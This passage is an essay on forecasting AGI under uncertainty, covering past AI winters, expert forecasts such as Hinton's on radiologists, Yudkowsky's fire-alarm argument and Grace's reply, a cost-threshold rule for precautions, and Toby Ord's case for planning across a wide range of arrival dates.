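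American researchers lost money for a different reason. In 1973 Congress, worried during the Vietnam era about military influence on universities, barred the defence research agency ARPA from funding work without a direct military purpose. ARPA had been the main funder of American AI. But Haigh doubts that the whole field had a winter in the 1970s. Membership of the Association for Computing Machinery's AI interest group grew from 1,241 in 1973 to about 3,500 by mid-1978. Membership measures interest rather than funding, so a few famous laboratories may have suffered while the field grew.

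The collapse of the late 1980s is better evidence that exaggeration does harm. In 1984 Drew McDermott of Yale warned fellow AI researchers that excessive expectations would end in disaster. He imagined military projects failing, companies losing interest and researchers renaming their work to get funding. Some people already called this an "AI winter", after the nuclear winter that scientists feared would follow a nuclear war. Much of what McDermott imagined had happened by the end of the decade, according to Haigh's next column, *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, in Communications of the ACM. The defence agency abandoned its self-driving vehicle in 1987, and the market for expert systems collapsed. Neural network researchers called their field machine learning or pattern recognition instead.

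Even then, broken promises were only part of the cause. The government was cutting budgets, and companies discovered that programs meant to replace experts needed new experts to maintain them. By 1989 the Digital Equipment Corporation, whose expert systems were the most famous, had 59 technical staff maintaining them. Haigh compares expert systems with relational databases, which store information in linked tables. Many people thought these impractical at first too, but their sellers prospered because customers could use them. Exaggeration probably made the fall of expert systems steeper, but their faults would have caused one even if nobody had ever mentioned general intelligence.

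### Advice to stop training radiologists

When Geoffrey Hinton made his 2016 forecast about radiologists, he also advised people to stop training them. By 2025 demand for them had risen. If hospitals had taken his advice, they would have had too few radiologists by the early 2020s, and they could not have fixed the shortage quickly because training takes years.

Hospitals also risked training people they would not need, but a surplus radiologist can move to another branch of medicine. Suppose, for illustration, that a shortage would do three times as much harm as a surplus. Hospitals should then have acted on Hinton's forecast and stopped training radiologists only if they were more than 75% sure that AI would take over the whole job. A program that reads scans better than a doctor can't necessarily do everything else a radiologist does.

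### The guard who is nearly always right

Scott Alexander described the opposite mistake in "Heuristics That Almost Always Work". A security guard at a pillow shop hears noises at night, and they are always the wind. He stops checking and is right 99.9% of the time, but the shop could replace him with a rock that has "THERE ARE NO ROBBERS" written on it. Alexander's other examples include a commentator who says that no new technology will change much, and who has a better record than his colleagues, who are sometimes fooled.

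Alexander also tells of a queen who promotes volcano experts for never raising a false alarm. After centuries, all her advisers follow the rule of always saying that the volcano is not erupting, so she learns nothing from their agreement.

The blogger thezvi replied in *Rock is Strong* that a rock is fine for anyone who only wants an answer that is almost always right. He also objected that the story assumes the guard is there to detect robbers. A guard may deter them just by sitting in his booth, since they can't tell that he has stopped listening. Someone who dismisses every AI announcement may likewise save busy readers a lot of time. But dismissing every announcement is useless to a government that wants to know when to prepare for AGI.

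### Waiting for an alarm

Some people are waiting for an advance that settles whether general intelligence is near. Yudkowsky's *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) argues that none will. He starts from a 1968 experiment in which students filled in a questionnaire while smoke entered the room. Students who were alone reacted 75% of the time, but those sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke reacted only 10% of the time. Yudkowsky thinks people stay because they are afraid of looking foolish, and that a fire alarm works mainly by letting everyone know that it is acceptable to leave. He argues that no AI advance short of AGI will make it acceptable to act in the same way, because people can always reply that the task was easier than it looked, as they could after Deep Blue won at chess.

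Yudkowsky doesn't expect experts to raise the alarm either. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he oversaw one. Yudkowsky once asked a panel of well-known researchers, most of whom thought AGI was far off, to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them gave tentative answers. He concluded that people who can't say what AI will be unable to do in two years have no basis for confident predictions about the next ten.

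Wright and Fermi are striking examples because success came soon after they doubted it. Many other people have said "fifty years" and been right. Yudkowsky accepts this, and argues that the forecast sounds the same whether it turns out to be right or wrong. If so, an expert's doubts are little evidence that AGI is far off, but they are not a sign that it is near either.

Grace (2021) disputes his account of fire alarms. In a filmed repeat of the smoke experiment, people sitting with actors stayed in the room even though a fire alarm was also ringing. In another film, people who heard an alarm waited for someone to tell them what to do. Grace agrees that embarrassment probably makes people too slow to respond to danger. But she thinks concern usually grows gradually, as evidence builds up and a few people risk embarrassment by speaking early. We therefore don't have to choose between acting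 before we are convinced and waiting until it is too late.

Opinion about AGI has since changed much as Grace described. In *Broad Timelines* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord cites a chart showing that, within five years, the average Metaculus forecast fell from about 50 years away to about five. No single event persuaded everyone. But Yudkowsky had also expected sceptics to shorten their forecasts as impressive results accumulated, while others went on disagreeing. People still dispute whether this gradual process is fast enough, and Grace herself wrote that it did not look obviously up to the challenge.

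### When is a precaution worth its cost?

How sure we need to be before acting depends on what the action costs. Suppose a precaution costs *C* and would prevent a loss *L*, which will otherwise happen with probability *p*. Without the precaution, the expected loss is *pL*. The precaution is therefore worth taking when *pL* is greater than *C*, or

*p* > *C*/*L*.

If checking a noise takes a dollar's worth of the guard's time and an unnoticed robbery costs $10,000, checking is worthwhile when the chance of a robber is above 1 in 10,000. One noise in 1,000 is a robber, so he should check every noise, even though he will find nothing 99.9% of the time.

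The same rule shows when a disagreement about AGI matters. The costs here are invented, and the loss is what would follow if AGI came within ten years and nobody had prepared.

| Cost of the precaution compared with the loss | Threshold | Someone who thinks AGI is 10% likely | Someone who thinks it is 40% likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 20 | 5% | Takes it | Takes it |
| 1 to 3 | 33% | Does not | Takes it |
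| 1 to 2 | 50% | Does not | Does not |

At a ratio of 1 to 20, the two people can disagree about the latest breakthrough and still agree on what to do, but at 1 to 3 their different estimates lead to different decisions. A new advance should change someone's decision only if it moves their estimate across the threshold. For example, a rise from 10% to 14% makes no difference to a precaution with a threshold of 5% or 33%.

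The simple rule assumes that the precaution works completely. If it prevents only a fraction *e* of the loss, the threshold becomes *C*/(*eL*). A precaution that costs a twentieth of the loss but prevents only a quarter of it has a threshold of 20%, so the two people no longer agree. The rule also assumes a single payment. If the same precaution worked completely but required a payment every year for ten years, it could cost half the loss, and the threshold could be as high as 50%.

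A public warning that turns out to be a false alarm also loses trust, whose value we can call *T*. A warning is worthwhile when *pL* is greater than *C* + (1 − *p*)*T*, which means *p* must exceed (*C* + *T*)/(*L* + *T*). With *C* = 1, *L* = 20 and *T* = 2, this threshold is 3/22, or about 14%. On these numbers, someone who thinks AGI is 10% likely has reason to prepare quietly but not to warn the public.

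How people word a warning affects how much trust they lose if it doesn't come true. Ord expects trouble when 2027 passes because many news outlets treated the scenario *AI 2027* as a precise prediction, though it was meant as an illustration. A forecaster who says that AGI might come before 2030 but probably won't stands to lose less trust if it doesn't.

Finally, people can abuse the rule by making *L* enormous. If the loss is human extinction, almost any probability seems to justify almost any cost. It then matters a great deal whether the precaution would reduce the danger at all, and a large *L* is no evidence that it would.

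### Planning for a wide range of dates

Many plans depend on exactly when AGI comes, not only on whether it comes within ten years. Ord thinks people should plan for the whole range of possible dates instead of choosing between early and late ones. He forecasts "transformative AI", loosely meaning AI that could take over the world if its aims conflicted with ours and that doubles the pace of scientific and technological progress. His median date is 2038, but his 80% range runs from three to a hundred years away.

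Even people known for expecting AGI soon are unsure when it will arrive. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, thinks 2028 is the most likely single year for the arrival of AI that is at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Yet he gives only a 27% chance that it will have arrived by then, and a 10% chance that it is more than 25 years away.

Ord warns that officials who hear of such uncertainty may simply pick the date that suits them. He compares them to a mayor who learns that a nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as before, because the experts think it may not erupt. Under the threshold rule, the mayor should take any fully effective precaution that costs less than 20% of the loss an eruption would cause. Certainty will probably come only when there is little time left to act, so waiting for it is no better.

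Planning only for an early date also has drawbacks. If transformative AI arrives in 2035, different governments and companies may be in charge, and work designed for today's situation may be wasted. Projects that take many years, such as founding a research field, would have had time to succeed. Ord almost didn't write *The Precipice* because he thought AGI might be too close, but he now considers the book one of the best things he has done. Another book would need about five years to have an effect, and he sees a 1 in 5 chance of transformative AI by then, so the risk of being too late reduces the book's expected value by only a fifth.

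Ord believes that governments and the public prepare too little for AGI arriving early, while people already working on AI risk may prepare too little for it arriving late. One reader of his essay disagreed, and put the chance that AI research will be fully automated within five years at 50%. The reader thought most people in the field should focus on early arrival, because it is more dangerous and easier to plan for, as the world will have changed less. Such work would also remain fairly useful if AGI came later, whereas long projects are less likely to help if it comes soon. Ord partly agrees. He accepts that each person's work on AI safety is more valuable today because fewer people do it now than will later.

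Whether it is better to prepare for early AGI or work on a long project can depend on whether the preparation stays useful if AGI comes late. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 20% chance that AGI comes within five years. A month spent preparing for early AGI is worth 3 units if AGI comes early and nothing if it comes late. A month spent on a long project is worth nothing if AGI comes early and 1 unit if it comes late. The long project is then better, with an expected value of 0.8 against 0.6. But if the preparation is worth even half a unit when AGI comes late, its expected value rises to 1.0 and it becomes the better choice. At a 50% chance of early AGI, the preparation is better whether or not it stays useful.

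These figures are for one extra month of work, and each month on the same problem usually adds less than the one before. So once many people are working on the near case, another person may do more good by starting a long project, even if they think AGI will probably come soon.
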